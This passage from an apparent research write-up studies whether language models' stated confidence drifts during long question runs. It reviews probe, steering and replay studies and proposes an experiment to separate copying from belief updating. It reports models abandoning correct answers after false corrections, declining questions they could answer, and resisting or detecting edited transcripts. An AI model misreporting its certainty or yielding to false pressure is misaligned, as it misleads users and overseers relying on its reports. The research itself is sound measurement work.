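If errors make further errors more likely, a calibrated model's stated confidence has to fall. As an illustration, suppose a model gets 5% of questions wrong in a fresh context, and let $s_t$ be the share of its first $t$ answers that were wrong. The chance of an error on the next question is

$$e_{t+1} = 0.05 + k\,s_t$$

where $k$ is the strength of self-conditioning. In the long run, the share of errors and the chance of another one become equal, so both settle at $0.05/(1-k)$. The table gives the expected accuracy for three invented values of $k$.

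| Answer | $k = 0$ | $k = 0.5$ | $k = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 11 | 95% | 91% | 86% |
| 101 | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| Long run | 95% | 90% | 75% |

With $k = 0.8$, average stated confidence should fall by 13 points by answer 101 to stay calibrated. A model that kept stating 95% would be 13 points overconfident by then, even though its ratings hadn't drifted. Comparing its ratings with a fresh-context baseline wouldn't reveal the overconfidence, because 95% is the right rating in a fresh context.

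The self-conditioning experiments didn't measure confidence, so nobody knows whether confidence ratings would fall along with accuracy. Rodionov and colleagues' maths ratings suggest that a model's ratings could reflect some of the decline, because Qwen3-32B gave fewer top ratings to less thoroughly checked working when it rated all of it in the same context. In an actual run the context also grows, and in their experiment the added context raised the ratings more than the weaker working lowered them.

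## Comparing the stated number with other measures of certainty

If a model's stated confidence rises from 80% to 90% over a run of equally hard questions, its estimate of its own accuracy may have risen, or it may be writing a higher number for the same estimate. Token probabilities, P(True) and readings of the model's internal activity can help distinguish these cases, because none of them requires the model to write a rating.

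### What a match or a mismatch can show

If stated confidence rises while the other measures stay the same, the change is probably in reporting, the step where the model turns its estimate into a written number. Pattern continuation would have this effect, because a series of earlier 90s is not evidence that the current answer is correct. If all the measures rise together, the estimate itself has more likely changed.

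A model's stated confidence can apparently change while its internal estimate stays the same. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compares stated and internal confidence in 30 models and reports that, on average, the two are weakly related for individual answers. Cues about attitude in the prompt raised the stated numbers without bringing them closer to the models' internal confidence.

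Neither inference is conclusive, though. Suppose a model learns that only 30% of its answers so far were right. It should state lower confidence from then on, but its token probabilities needn't change, because they measure only how likely it is to write each answer. "Lisbon" can remain far more likely than "Porto" while the stated confidence falls, and that fall reflects a real change in the model's estimate of its accuracy.

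Token probability and stated confidence can also rise together for different reasons. After twenty short answers, the format of the next one is clear, which can raise its token probability. If those answers came with high ratings, the model may also copy them, which raises its next rating. An experimenter who saw both numbers rise might wrongly conclude that the model had become more certain of its answers.

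### Four measures after the same message

*Not One Belief* follows four measures through the same conversations. In its main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 items from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and then got one of four follow-up messages:

- Re-asking: the user asks for the answer again and tells the model not to change it unless it is sure it was wrong.
- Agreement: the user says the answer is correct and asks for it again.
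- Wrong correction: the user says the model is wrong and names a plausible wrong answer.
- Right correction: the user says the model is wrong and names the correct answer.

The first answer is the same in all four versions. Besides stated confidence, token probability and P(True), the experiment uses a probe, a simple formula that extracts information from a model's internal activity. The experimenter trained the probe to separate right first answers from wrong ones, then applied it to the second answers without retraining it. The table shows the average change from the first answer to the second, in percentage points. Accuracy on the first answers was 59.5%.

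| Follow-up | Accuracy afterwards | Stated confidence | Token probability | Probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-asking | 57.0% | −10 | +14 | +15 | +0.7 |
| Agreement | 56.5% | −10 | +14 | +15 | +0.2 |
| Wrong correction | 44.5% | −17 | +2 | −3 | −25.8 |
| Right correction | 84.5% | −15 | +9 | +17 | −0.3 |

When the model is asked again, it seems less sure if judged by its stated confidence, more sure if judged by its token probabilities, and equally sure if judged by P(True). After the right correction, its stated confidence fell by 15 points, while its accuracy rose by 25 points.

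P(True) responded mainly to contradiction. It fell by 84.5 points when the model changed a right answer to a wrong one after a false correction. The probe's reading rose by 38 points on wrong answers that the model kept after re-asking, so it depended more on whether the model kept its answer than on whether the answer was true. On questions the probe hadn't seen in training, this result held for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B but not for four other models. A rise in the probe's reading is therefore weak evidence that a model has become surer of being right.

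The paper attributes the fall in Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence to the number of turns, but its own results are evidence against this. The short message "Again, briefly." lowered stated confidence by only 1 point, while the longer request to answer again lowered it by 10, even though each adds one turn. The longer request's mention of possibly being wrong probably doesn't explain the difference, because agreement also lowered confidence by 10 points. The placebo turns described earlier had no consistent effect on stated confidence.

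Qwen2.5-7B's ratings are also strangely low. Its stated confidence averaged 28% on first answers, although 59% of them were right. The expected calibration error was .497, well above the 31-point gap between those averages, so some ratings must have been much too high and others much too low. The AUROC was .564, so right and wrong answers got similar ratings. These figures are easiest to explain if roughly 70% of the ratings were close to 0 and most of the rest were close to 100. The average may then have fallen because more ratings were near zero, not because confidence gradually declined. That would be a milder form of the clustering at zero described earlier for Llama-3. In Kim and Kang's experiments, which used a different prompt, Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence on TriviaQA was higher than its accuracy.

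Calibration error also moved in opposite directions after the wrong correction, falling from .497 to .375 for stated confidence and rising from .230 to .411 for token probability. Judged by stated confidence alone, misleading the model improved its calibration, although the average rating was still about 34 points below accuracy, no closer than before.

### Taking the answer out of the message

A correction includes a statement that the model is wrong and a different answer, and either could lead the model to change its answer. To separate their effects, the experimenter removed one or the other. Of the 200 first answers, 81 were wrong and 119 were right.

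| Message | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accusation only | 12 | 71 | −16 |
| Right answer only | 57 | 10 | −8 |
| Accusation and right answer | 65 | 15 | −15 |
| Wrong answer only | 1 | 77 | −14 |
| Accusation and wrong answer | 0 | 30 | −17 |

Naming the right answer corrected most errors, with or without the accusation. The accusation alone mostly changed right answers to wrong ones, as if it had made the model choose more randomly. Re-asking corrected no errors, and agreement corrected two. Messages with and without an answer differed in the same way across 27 everyday rewordings, and in the other models and question sets.

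Stated confidence doesn't show this split. It fell whether the message contained a true answer, a false one or none, so the evidence about the answer doesn't fully explain the drop. It fell less when the message gave the right answer without an accusation, which suggests that tone had some influence.

Most of this work is exploratory, but *Not One Belief* predicted before data collection that stated confidence would rise after a wrong correction while the probe's estimate would not. Stated confidence instead fell by 17 points, and the paper reports the prediction as failed.

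### The token score depends on the text before it

Token probability isn't a fixed standard for comparison, because the same answer gets a different probability after different text. Kim and Kang measured how much this matters across five open models and four question sets (20 combinations). They kept each model's answer, its stated confidence and the mark for correctness unchanged, and read the token probability of that answer in different contexts.

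The same answers had an average token probability of .149 after the bare question and .732 after the prompt that had produced them, which asks for a best guess and a probability. The 58-point difference therefore comes entirely from the context. The instruction caused most of the effect on the comparison with stated confidence, and where the answer began in the prompt had little effect.

Changing the context can change which measure looks better. The average gap in calibration error between stated and token confidence was .304 with the bare question, and changing the context moved it by .287. In eight of the 20 combinations, the better-calibrated measure changed. Token probability also became better at ranking answers, with its AUROC rising from .568 to .757. The AUROC of stated confidence stayed at .702 because the ratings hadn't changed.

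In a run, the text before the answer changes with every question. Token probability could rise between question 1 and question 60 because the model has seen more examples of how to answer, even if its answers are no more likely to be correct. Kim and Kang tested single questions, so the size of this effect in a long run is unknown. Experimenters can check for it by comparing the token probabilities of the same answers in the run and in fresh contexts.

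Stated confidence also has a weakness as a measure of correctness, since models often fail to rate a correct answer above a wrong one. Kim and Kang gave models an answer to rate without saying who had written it. The correct answer got only 5.6 points more confidence than another model's wrong answer to the same question. In 46% of pairs the ratings were equal, and in 22% the wrong answer got the higher one. The models could recognise an absurd answer, however. When the answer offered was the correct answer to a different question, they gave it only 18% confidence on average.

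An answer's wording affected its rating more than whether it was right or plausibly wrong. On TriviaQA, the models rated a correct answer 11.4 points higher in the dataset's standard form than in the first alternative form listed. The standard form was also closer to how the models write answers. If a model's answers settle into a more familiar style during a run, its ratings could rise for that reason alone.

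### An evaluation formed along with the answer

Despite these weaknesses, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that a model bases its rating on something it computed earlier, rather than making it up when asked. The experiments mainly used Gemma 3 27B on single questions. The prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a line break, and then the request for a rating. A model processes text from left to right, so its internal state at the line break can't depend on the request that follows.

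The researchers first used steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to the model's internal activity. Their pattern was the difference between the average activity on high-confidence and low-confidence questions. Adding it at the line break raised the rating, and subtracting it there lowered it. Steering one token later had no effect. Steering at the colon just before the rating changed the rating again, but in later layers of the network, which suggests that the information travels from the line break to the colon.

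They then copied the model's internal state at the line break from a question with a low rating into one with a high rating. The second question's rating fell, although the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. Copying between two questions with high ratings didn't have this effect. The internal state at the line break therefore seems to hold information about confidence itself, not just about the particular answer.

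In another experiment, the researchers blocked the colon from receiving information directly from the question and answer. About 10% of ratings changed, no more than when they blocked an irrelevant position. Blocking the line break changed up to 21%, at least with a short prompt. Most ratings stayed the same even then, so there must be other routes. Kumaran and colleagues describe the stored evaluation as the dominant pathway in their setting but not necessarily the only one.

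The stored evaluation is also more than a summary of token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the internal state at the line break explained 38%. A mismatch between stated confidence and token probability is therefore normal even in a fresh context, so only a change in the mismatch over the run is relevant to drift.

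In a run, this internal state may also depend on earlier ratings. At the line break after answer 13, the transcript contains 12 ratings, and attention can bring information from them into that position. A probe trained to predict the stated number might then detect a rating the model is about to copy. If the probe's reading rose along with stated confidence, the rise would look like a growing internal estimate. Kumaran and colleagues didn't test conversations with earlier ratings.

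### Confidence and the decision to answer

If a model's confidence rating reflects an estimate that the model uses, the rating should relate to the model's behavior. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tests this by letting models decline to answer. GPT-4o answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions and got 63.7% right. When allowed to decline the same questions, it declined 56.6% and got 69.1% of the rest right.

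The model's confidence in the earlier round, measured by calibrated token probability, predicted which questions it would decline. At about 77% confidence, it was equally likely to answer or decline. Question difficulty added little to the prediction once the analysis included confidence.

To test for a causal effect, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B towards low or high confidence on 500 questions. The model declined 66.5% of questions under the strongest steering towards low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest steering towards high confidence. This is good evidence that the steered activity affects the decision to decline, but less clear evidence that the activity represents confidence. The researchers built the steering pattern by comparing questions on which the model strongly preferred answering over declining with questions on which it only slightly preferred answering, so the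 pattern could partly represent a general inclination to decline.

The models also followed instructions about how sure they should be before answering, but only roughly. When the researchers told GPT-4o to answer only above a given level of confidence, it declined more often as the level rose. But on questions where its confidence was 80%, it declined about half the time when the required level was only 46%.

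Stated confidence, which also helped to predict these decisions, had a correlation of only .3 to .4 with calibrated token probability. In Gemma, the internal state just before the answer explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in calibrated token probability. Both measures therefore seem to be incomplete readings of the same richer state. One of them can move while the other stands still because a different part of that state has changed, which again makes a mismatch hard to attribute to reporting alone. (Kumaran and colleagues found little influence on ratings from the state just before the answer. Their questions had no options to choose from, so the model had less to evaluate at that point.)

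A model given the option to decline can also decline many questions it is able to answer correctly. In *Not One Belief*, Qwen2.5-7B declined 94% of the questions it had twice answered wrongly, but also 62% of those it had twice answered correctly.

### Ratings that never enter the transcript

All these comparisons become harder if asking for a rating changes the conversation. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, avoided this with replay measurement. After each turn, they asked for a rating from 0 to 9 in a copy of the conversation, so the request stayed out of the original. They studied reports of affect rather than confidence, asking models how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were. They generated 100 ten-turn conversations for each of eight open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

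They also didn't wait for the model to pick a digit. They took the probability $p_t(i)$ of each digit $i$ at turn $t$ and calculated the expected digit:

$$r_t = \sum_{i=0}^{9} i \, p_t(i)$$

If the model gives 7 a probability of .5, 8 a probability of .3 and 9 a probability of .2, the expected digit is 7.7. If the probabilities then change to .4, .3 and .3, the expected digit rises to 7.9, but greedy decoding still gives 7. A small drift can therefore change the expected digit long before it changes the number the model writes.

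The ratings for all four states rose by an average of 0.30 to 0.86 points over the ten turns. No rating entered the transcript, so ratings of affect, at least, can drift without the models copying their earlier ones.

Martorell and Bianchi trained a probe on the model's internal activity for each state and read it over the model's ordinary reply, before asking for a rating. The probe readings for happiness, interest and focus fell on average while the ratings rose. Impulsivity was the only state for which both rose. Even where rating and probe had a significant positive relation, the probe explained only 2.0% of the variation in ratings. It explained 13.6% when the researchers read it after the request, just before the model wrote the digit.

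The request shifted the probe readings by about three standard deviations, but so did a neutral request to rate the length of the last reply. The shift therefore probably comes more from preparing to write a single digit than from thinking about a feeling. The relation is stronger after the request, but this may also be partly circular, because the model is already computing the rating at that point.

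Steering along the probes' directions changed the ratings as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. But the rating was most closely related to the probe for its own state in only nine of the 32. The models seem to use some of this internal information, but not in a way that makes the rating a reliable measure of that state.

The method can separate the effect of earlier answers on stated confidence from the effect of earlier ratings. If stated confidence still drifts over 100 answers when no ratings enter the transcript, the earlier ratings aren't necessary for the drift. An experimenter can also read the internal state before and after the request for a rating, to avoid mistaking an effect of asking for an effect of the run. The formula works best with a short scale, because a rating from 0 to 100 can take several tokens.

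These results may not apply when a model reports how happy it is. A model can check an answer against its stored knowledge, and the evidence from Gemma suggests that it does so before anyone asks how confident it is. It may have no comparable way to check a report of its happiness.

### How an estimate and copying can share one number

Evidence that a model has a real internal estimate of its certainty doesn't count against copying earlier ratings, because both can add to the scores that determine how probable each rating is. The evaluation of the current answer might raise the score for 70, while the row of 90s in the transcript raises the score for 90.

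Adding a fixed amount to a rating's score multiplies the odds of that rating. Suppose the model writes only 70 or 90, and the earlier ratings multiply the odds of 90 by four.

| Current question | Probability of 90 in a fresh context | Probability of 90 in the run | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 97% | 88 → 89.5 |
| Uncertain | 20% | 50% | 74 → 80 |
| Very hard | 1% | 4% | 70.2 → 70.8 |

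The same pull moves the rating by 6 points on the uncertain question and by less than 2 on the others. The expected ratings stay in the same order, so they can still separate likely from unlikely answers while their average drifts up. Steering the internal estimate would still change the ratings too. A model could therefore pass the tests of Kumaran and colleagues at question 60 and still be partly copying.

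*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) points out that any model could receive another model's conversation history and continue as if it had written it. The paper therefore argues that a report which draws on that history may not be valid introspection. If a different model continued the quiz from question 60, it would have the same row of 90s in its context but would evaluate the answers with its own knowledge. If its ratings shifted from its fresh-context baseline about as much as the first model's did, the cause would probably be the shared transcript, not anything particular to the first model's internal estimate.

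## An experiment that separates the explanations

Each explanation for drift depends on a different part of the transcript, so changing one part at a time can separate the explanations. Nobody seems to have run the experiment proposed below, and numbers without a named source are invented examples.

### The basic run and its baseline

The experimenter starts with a large pool of short factual questions and asks each question ten times, each time in a fresh context with the same instructions that will later open the run. The experimenter uses five of the ten confidence ratings to select 100 questions whose ratings average between 60 and 90, which leaves room for the ratings to rise or fall. The average of the other five ratings is the baseline. *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, a 2025 paper on whether models' probabilities are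 coherent, also averages five outputs to reduce sampling noise.

Using the same ratings to select questions and to set their baselines would create false drift. Suppose a question gets a rating of 70 half the time and 90 the other half. If the experimenter keeps it because it happened to get 70, and then uses that 70 as the baseline, its rating in the run will average 80 and seem to have risen by 10 points.

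The model then answers all 100 questions in one conversation, in shuffled order, and rates each answer from 0 to 100. Nobody marks the answers. Every further run uses a new order. If $r_t$ is the rating at position $t$ and $f_t$ is the baseline for the same question, the measure of drift is the average difference over all runs:

$$D_t = \text{average of } (r_t - f_t)$$

At question 1 the transcript is the same as in a fresh context, so $D_1$ should be zero apart from random variation. If $D_{100}$ is 6, stated confidence has drifted up by 6 points by question 100.

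The model may give a different answer in the run than in a fresh context, in which case the two ratings are about different claims. To account for this, the experimenter also puts each answer from the run into the model's turn of a fresh context and asks for a rating there. Suppose the model rates an answer 89 in the run and 84 in a fresh context, and rates the answer it usually gives in a fresh context 80. Then five points of the nine-point difference come from the change of context, and four come from the change of answer.

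To test the causes, the experimenter saves the transcript after question 50 and continues it in several copies, each with one change. All copies get the same next 50 questions in the same order, unless the change is to the topic.

### What each explanation predicts

Suppose the model's confidence ratings average 80 when each question is asked in a fresh context, but have risen to about 90 by question 50 of the run. The table shows what should happen after each change if one explanation accounted for the whole rise.

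| Change to the transcript | Copying | Belief updating | Attachment to own answers | Comparison with earlier answers | Growing conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete ratings, keep answers | Drift disappears | Drift stays | Drift stays | Drift shrinks | Drift stays |
| Hide answers, keep ratings | Drift stays | Drift mostly stays | Drift disappears | Drift shrinks | Stays if length is the cause, shrinks if old errors are |
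| Raise or lower earlier ratings by 10 | Later ratings follow | No change | No change | Later ratings follow | No change |
| Ask for the probability of being wrong | Near 90 | Near 10 | Near 10 | Near 10 | Near 10 |
| Report true or false results | No change | Ratings follow the reports | No change | No change | No change |
| Add 50 empty turns | No change | No change | No change | No change | Drift grows |
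| Switch to a new topic | Drift stays | Drift shrinks | Drift stays | Drift stays | Drift stays |

Deleting ratings or hiding answers also shortens the transcript, so the experimenter should replace them with neutral text of the same length. After ratings are deleted, new ones must also stay out of the transcript, so the experimenter has to collect later ratings by replay measurement.

Editing a model's earlier ratings doesn't show whether it copies them or rates each answer relative to the last one, because the edited number would affect the next rating either way. Editing also can't rule out that the model uses its old ratings as evidence, unless the experimenter tells it that the numbers are random.

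The feedback condition needs three replies of equal length, such as "Result: right", "Result: wrong" and "Result: saved". In the true version, the replies match the answer key. In the false version, the experimenter sets the share of "right" replies at 30% or 90% in advance and assigns the replies at random, regardless of what the model answered. The replies shouldn't name the correct answer, because *Not One Belief* found that naming an answer has a separate effect.

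The topic could change from history in the first 50 questions to chemistry in the next 50. If the model's confidence is based on signs that it answered the history questions well, it has less basis for confidence about chemistry. A model that is copying its earlier confidence ratings should continue the same pattern after the switch, although the pattern may be tied to the subject, as the experiments with repeated phrases suggested.

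### Reversing the scale

Reversing the scale separates the explanations most clearly of these tests. At question 51, the experimenter asks the model for the probability that its answer is *wrong*. In a fresh context, questions that normally get 80 should then get about 20. If stated confidence has drifted up to 90 during the run, a model that copies its earlier numbers will still write 90, while a model that has become surer of its answers will write 10, which is the same belief on the new scale.

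Partial copying also shows up clearly. Take the simple copying model from earlier, with a weight of only 0.1 on the earlier ratings. In the ordinary format it gives

$$0.9 \times 80 + 0.1 \times 90 = 81$$

which is only one point above the baseline. On the reversed scale it gives

$$0.9 \times 20 + 0.1 \times 90 = 27$$

which is seven points above. Turned back into confidence, 27 means 73%, so copying now makes the model look less sure than in a fresh context, while a carried-over belief makes it look more sure. In the ordinary format, both push the rating up.

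A rating of 90 could also mean that the model has misread or ignored the new instruction and is still stating the probability that its answer is right. Comparing easy questions with hard ones can check this. The table uses an easy question that gets 98 in a fresh context and a hard one that gets 60.

| What the model does after the switch | Easy question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the instruction, with nothing carried over | 2 | 40 |
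| Ignores the instruction | 98 | 60 |
| Copies 90 every time | 90 | 90 |
| Follows the instruction but copies with a weight of 0.5 | 46 | 65 |

A model gives the hard question the higher number if it follows the instruction, even if it copies half of the time, and the lower number if it ignores the instruction. The experimenter needs the individual ratings as well as their averages, because a model that follows the instruction in half the runs and ignores it in the other half averages 50 on both questions, while its ratings of the easy one split into 2s and 98s.

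Models seem to rarely misread the confidence question outside a run. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 rate 99 fixed trivia answers in separate calls. They also asked the models for the probability that each answer was incorrect and subtracted it from one. The result differed from the original rating by an average of 4.3 points for DeepSeek and 6.6 for Claude. Rewording the original question without reversing it moved the ratings by 8.4 and 5.3 points, respectively.

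Only 4% of DeepSeek's ratings and 7% of Claude's changed by 20 points or more. A model that misread the reversed question about an answer it rates at 60% or higher would change its rating by at least that much, so few of these answers can have been misreadings. If a model follows the reversed instruction in fresh contexts but ignores it after 50 questions, the run has caused the failure. The model would then be continuing the old task, which is different from copying a number.

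Models might also be biased toward writing high numbers such as 90. A mirrored run controls for this. For the first 50 questions, the model states the probability that its answer is wrong, and its ratings settle near 10. From question 51, it states the probability that its answer is right. Copying earlier ratings predicts 10 after this switch, while a carried-over belief predicts 90. A bias toward high numbers predicts 90 after the switch in both runs.

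The experimenter can build the mirrored history without a new run by subtracting each old rating from 100 and changing the instruction to match. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) applies a similar transformation to simulated opinions, replacing a claim with its opposite and subtracting from one the earlier probabilities given by the agent and its peers. The paper also notes that the rules of probability alone don't force answers from separate contexts to agree, so the experimenter should measure any mismatch in fresh contexts and subtract it.

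Reversing the scale can't by itself detect a model that copies its earlier *level* of confidence instead of the number, because such a model would convert "very sure" to 10. Editing the earlier ratings as well makes this copying detectable. If the experimenter first lowers the old ratings from 90 to 60, a model that copies the number would report 60, one that copies the level would report 40, and one that bases its confidence on the questions would still report 10.

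A second test is to switch to a scale from 0 to 20. A rating of 90 is equivalent to 18 on that scale, so a model that copies an earlier 90 would write a number outside the range. In Dai and Wang's single-question experiments, the six main models wrote clearly out-of-range numbers on this scale at most 0.8% of the time, so even a few 90s would stand out.

### A regression for the whole run

A regression estimates how much each influence contributes while holding the others fixed. For this design it could be

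$$r_t = a + b\,f_t + c\,r_{t-1} + d\,s_{t-1} + g\log_2 t + \text{error}$$

where $s_{t-1}$ is the share of earlier answers that the transcript reports as right, from 0 to 1. Runs without feedback leave that term out. The analysis starts at question 2, since question 1 has no previous rating. The coefficients mean the following:

- $b$ measures how far the rating still depends on the question. If $b = 1$, a question with a baseline 10 points higher also gets 10 points more in the run.
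- $c$ is the number of points the rating rises when the previous rating was one point higher.
- $d$ is the difference between a record with every answer right and one with every answer wrong. If $d = 40$, raising the reported share from 0.5 to 0.8 adds 12 points.
- $g$ is the change with position that the other terms don't explain, in points per doubling. From question 1 to question 100 the position doubles about 6.6 times, so $g = 0.45$ adds up to 3 points.

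Martorell and Bianchi also used the logarithm of the turn number in their analysis of affect ratings, which seemed to change most between the first and second turns. They gave each conversation its own starting level and slope, which is also necessary in this regression.

The coefficient $g$ measures only the part of the drift that does not pass through the previous rating. If $c = 0.5$, an effect that adds one point to every rating eventually raises the ratings by two points, because each rating also gains half of the previous rating's rise. $D_t$ still measures how far confidence has moved, and the regression helps explain why it moved.

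A positive $c$ is not proof of copying. Suppose the model decides early in half of the runs that the quiz is easy and then averages 90, and decides in the other half that it is hard and averages 70. Within a run, its ratings vary independently with a standard deviation of 5. Across all runs, the correlation between neighbouring ratings is

$$\frac{10^2}{10^2 + 5^2} = 0.8$$

although the model never looks at its previous rating. Separate starting levels for each run remove this correlation. They don't remove it if the model's view of the quiz changes gradually during the run, and the urn described earlier shows that copying and learning can produce exactly the same ratings.

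Studies of human judges show that such correlations can have several causes. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (Wang and Pananjady, 2022) reviews research in which neighbouring judgements resemble each other because an earlier item primes the judge. In other studies, such as those of court decisions and loan reviews, neighbouring judgements differ more than they would by chance, perhaps because people expect good and bad cases to alternate. The two tendencies could cancel out, so a $c$ of zero wouldn't rule out copying either.

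Random edits give a much better estimate. Before each new question, the experimenter randomly adds 10 points to the previous rating, subtracts 10, or leaves it alone. Nothing else in the transcript is related to the edit, so if the next rating is on average 4 points higher after an increase than after a decrease, the displayed number caused the difference. The effect is 4 points for a 20-point change, or $c = 0.2$.

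Adding the previous question's baseline, $f_{t-1}$, helps separate copying from comparison. A model that copies with weight $w$ has coefficients of $1-w$ on the current baseline, $w$ on the previous rating and zero on the previous baseline. A model that adjusts its last rating by the difference between the two baselines has coefficients of 1, 1 and −1, in the same order. If the model compares the current answer with more than one earlier answer, the current question's rank among all the questions so far is a better predictor. Wang and Pananjady's model of human judges uses this rank together with position.

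The regression treats a step from 60 to 70 as equal to a step from 90 to 100, which may be wrong for ratings near a ceiling. Statistical models for human raters offer alternatives. The *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026), for example, drops the usual assumption that scoring order doesn't affect how severe or consistent a rater is.

### How many runs the experiment needs

Suppose the experimenter wants to detect a shift of 3 points, and the differences between run ratings and baselines have a standard deviation of 10. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of that size, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. The required number of independent pairs is

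$$n = \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84) \times 10}{3}\right)^2 \approx 87.1$$

or 88 after rounding up. The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.

The ratings in a single run of 100 questions influence one another, so the run doesn't provide 88 independent pairs. *Characterising divergence between heuristic and language-model ratings of mobile user interface quality* (2026) describes a similar problem with models that rated each app screen on three qualities in one response. The correlation between two of the qualities reached .97, compared with .74 for a rule-based score. The paper therefore treats its 18 results as only six independent ones.

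If the experimenter uses $m$ ratings from each run and any two of them have correlation $\rho$, the required number of ratings grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. The table shows this for the last ten ratings of each run.

| Correlation within a run | Ratings needed | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 168 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 484 | 49 |
| 1 | 880 | 88 |

If lock-in is complete, ten ratings carry no more information than one, so the experiment needs 88 runs. This is a sensible number to plan for because nobody knows the correlation in advance. Testing all seven changes with a correspondingly stricter threshold raises the number to about 139.

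If two conditions are compared using separate runs, the noise of both enters the comparison, and each condition needs about 175 runs. The experimenter can avoid this by continuing copies of the same saved transcript under each condition and comparing the copies pair by pair. If the differences within pairs also have a standard deviation of 10, 88 transcripts are enough.

The reversed scale needs far fewer independent pairs to detect the shift. With a copying weight of 0.1, the shift is 1 point in the ordinary format, which takes about 785 pairs to detect, and 7 points on the reversed scale, which takes about 16.

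All these runs use the same 100 questions, so more runs make the result more certain only for those questions. Repeating the experiment with a second set of 100 would show whether the result holds for other questions.

### Threats to validity

Drift can be completely hidden when a model's stated confidence is already near the top of the scale. *Geometric Parrots* (2026), a study of models that take both images and text, found that three identical assertions could make a model abandon a correct answer while its stated confidence stayed about the same. No model's average confidence moved by more than 7.9 points in any condition. Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged about 98% before and after, but in one condition only 918 of its 1,658 pairs of answers had two valid ratings. An experiment on drift should therefore also report how many ratings are missing at each position in the run.

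Removing the lower part of the scale doesn't help. When Dai and Wang replaced the 0–100 scale with 60–100, the models' ratings clustered even more tightly near the top. All seven models they tested on a 0–20 scale separated right from wrong answers more efficiently than they did on the 0–100 scale.

The run and the baseline need the same temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the software picks tokens. At temperature zero, repeating a run in the same order adds almost no information, so each repetition needs a new order. Some services don't let the experimenter set the temperature. Meyer and colleagues had to use the provider's default for Claude Sonnet 5 because its interface rejected a temperature setting.

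Hidden reasoning makes the causes harder to trace. A reasoning model might repeat a rating of 90 to stay consistent with its earlier ratings or because it uses them as evidence, and the number would be the same either way. Running the experiment with reasoning on and off shows whether reasoning matters. Where the reasoning is readable, the experimenter can also count how often it refers to earlier ratings. The length of the reasoning is worth recording too, since longer contexts shortened it in the experiments described earlier.

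Chat software may silently drop or summarise the early part of a long conversation. The ratings at question 100 would then depend on a different transcript from the one the experimenter saved. Sending the full conversation with every request reduces this risk. As a check, the experimenter can put a random code word in the first message and ask for it at question 100 in a copy of the conversation.

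Edited ratings create a different problem, because a model may recognise text that it didn't write. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested this with harmless preferences, such as indie or blockbuster games, by inserting text that argued for the option the model doesn't normally choose. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised the insertion in 9 to 35% of cases, depending on where the text was inserted, and never mistook its own text for an insertion. Models that were only asked to continue a tampered conversation almost never mentioned the tampering.

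Models can also resist an edit without recognising it. In the condition most like an edited run, the researchers inserted a complete earlier reply. In 28% of cases, Claude Opus 4.5 moved back towards its usual preference without identifying the reply as foreign, while in only 4% it identified the reply but went along with it. A model that ignores edited ratings in this way would look exactly like one that bases its confidence on the questions.

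The model should be less likely to notice small edits. Wang and colleagues found that Anthropic's models detected inserted reasoning much more often after another model had reworded it. Hidden formatting tags, which the test software had added by accident, also gave Claude a clue that the text had been inserted. The experimenter should therefore leave the answers as the model wrote them and change only the digits, using numbers the model often writes.

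As a control, the experimenter can make a sham edit, replacing each old rating with another that the model gave the same answer in a fresh context, while keeping the average rating the same. If later ratings still change, something other than the average rating is responsible. The experimenter can also ask the model, in a copy of the conversation, whether the ratings look like its own. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) uses a question of this kind, telling the model there is a 50% chance that researchers wrote the start of its reply. The question has to come last because Wang and colleagues found that warning models beforehand increased both resistance and false alarms.

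### Which parts researchers have already tested

Existing studies cover several cells of the prediction table, but mostly with short conversations or ratings of something other than confidence. Martorell and Bianchi found drift in ratings of affect even when they kept all ratings out of the transcript for ten turns. Marks and Vollberg's second experiment, also on affect, kept the model's earlier ratings in view but removed its gambling choices so that it couldn't settle into a habit of choosing. Their first experiment kept both in view, but it used a different task, so comparing the two experiments doesn't isolate the effect of removing the choices.

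In its latitude experiments, *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* showed or hid the model's answer over two turns and measured token probability. It replaced the answer with a wrong one only in a separate test with odd and even numbers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested attachment by placing the same answer in either the model's turn or the user's. An experimenter could do the same with a whole history of answers. Zhang and colleagues' placebo exchange covers the empty turns, but only one at a time.

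The memory experiment by Ranjan and colleagues is the closest match for feedback, because it compared conversations with and without corrective feedback at both lengths. Feedback lowered the models' confidence ratings, more so in the longer conversations. Average accuracy was about 57% with or without feedback. The drop in confidence could be a reasonable response to many reported errors, but feedback also made the ratings a worse guide to which judgements were correct. The experiment did not include false feedback, and the conversations without feedback did not have a neutral reply of the same length in its place.

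Studies have so far changed the rating format only between separate prompts. Kumaran collected ratings in words and, in a separate call, ratings from 0 to 100 for the same answers. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compared scales of 0–1, 0–10 and 0–100%, along with different wordings, and found that larger models gave more stable ratings across them. These results can serve as a baseline for how a format change affects ratings in a fresh context, but they don't show what happens when the change comes after 50 ratings in the old format.

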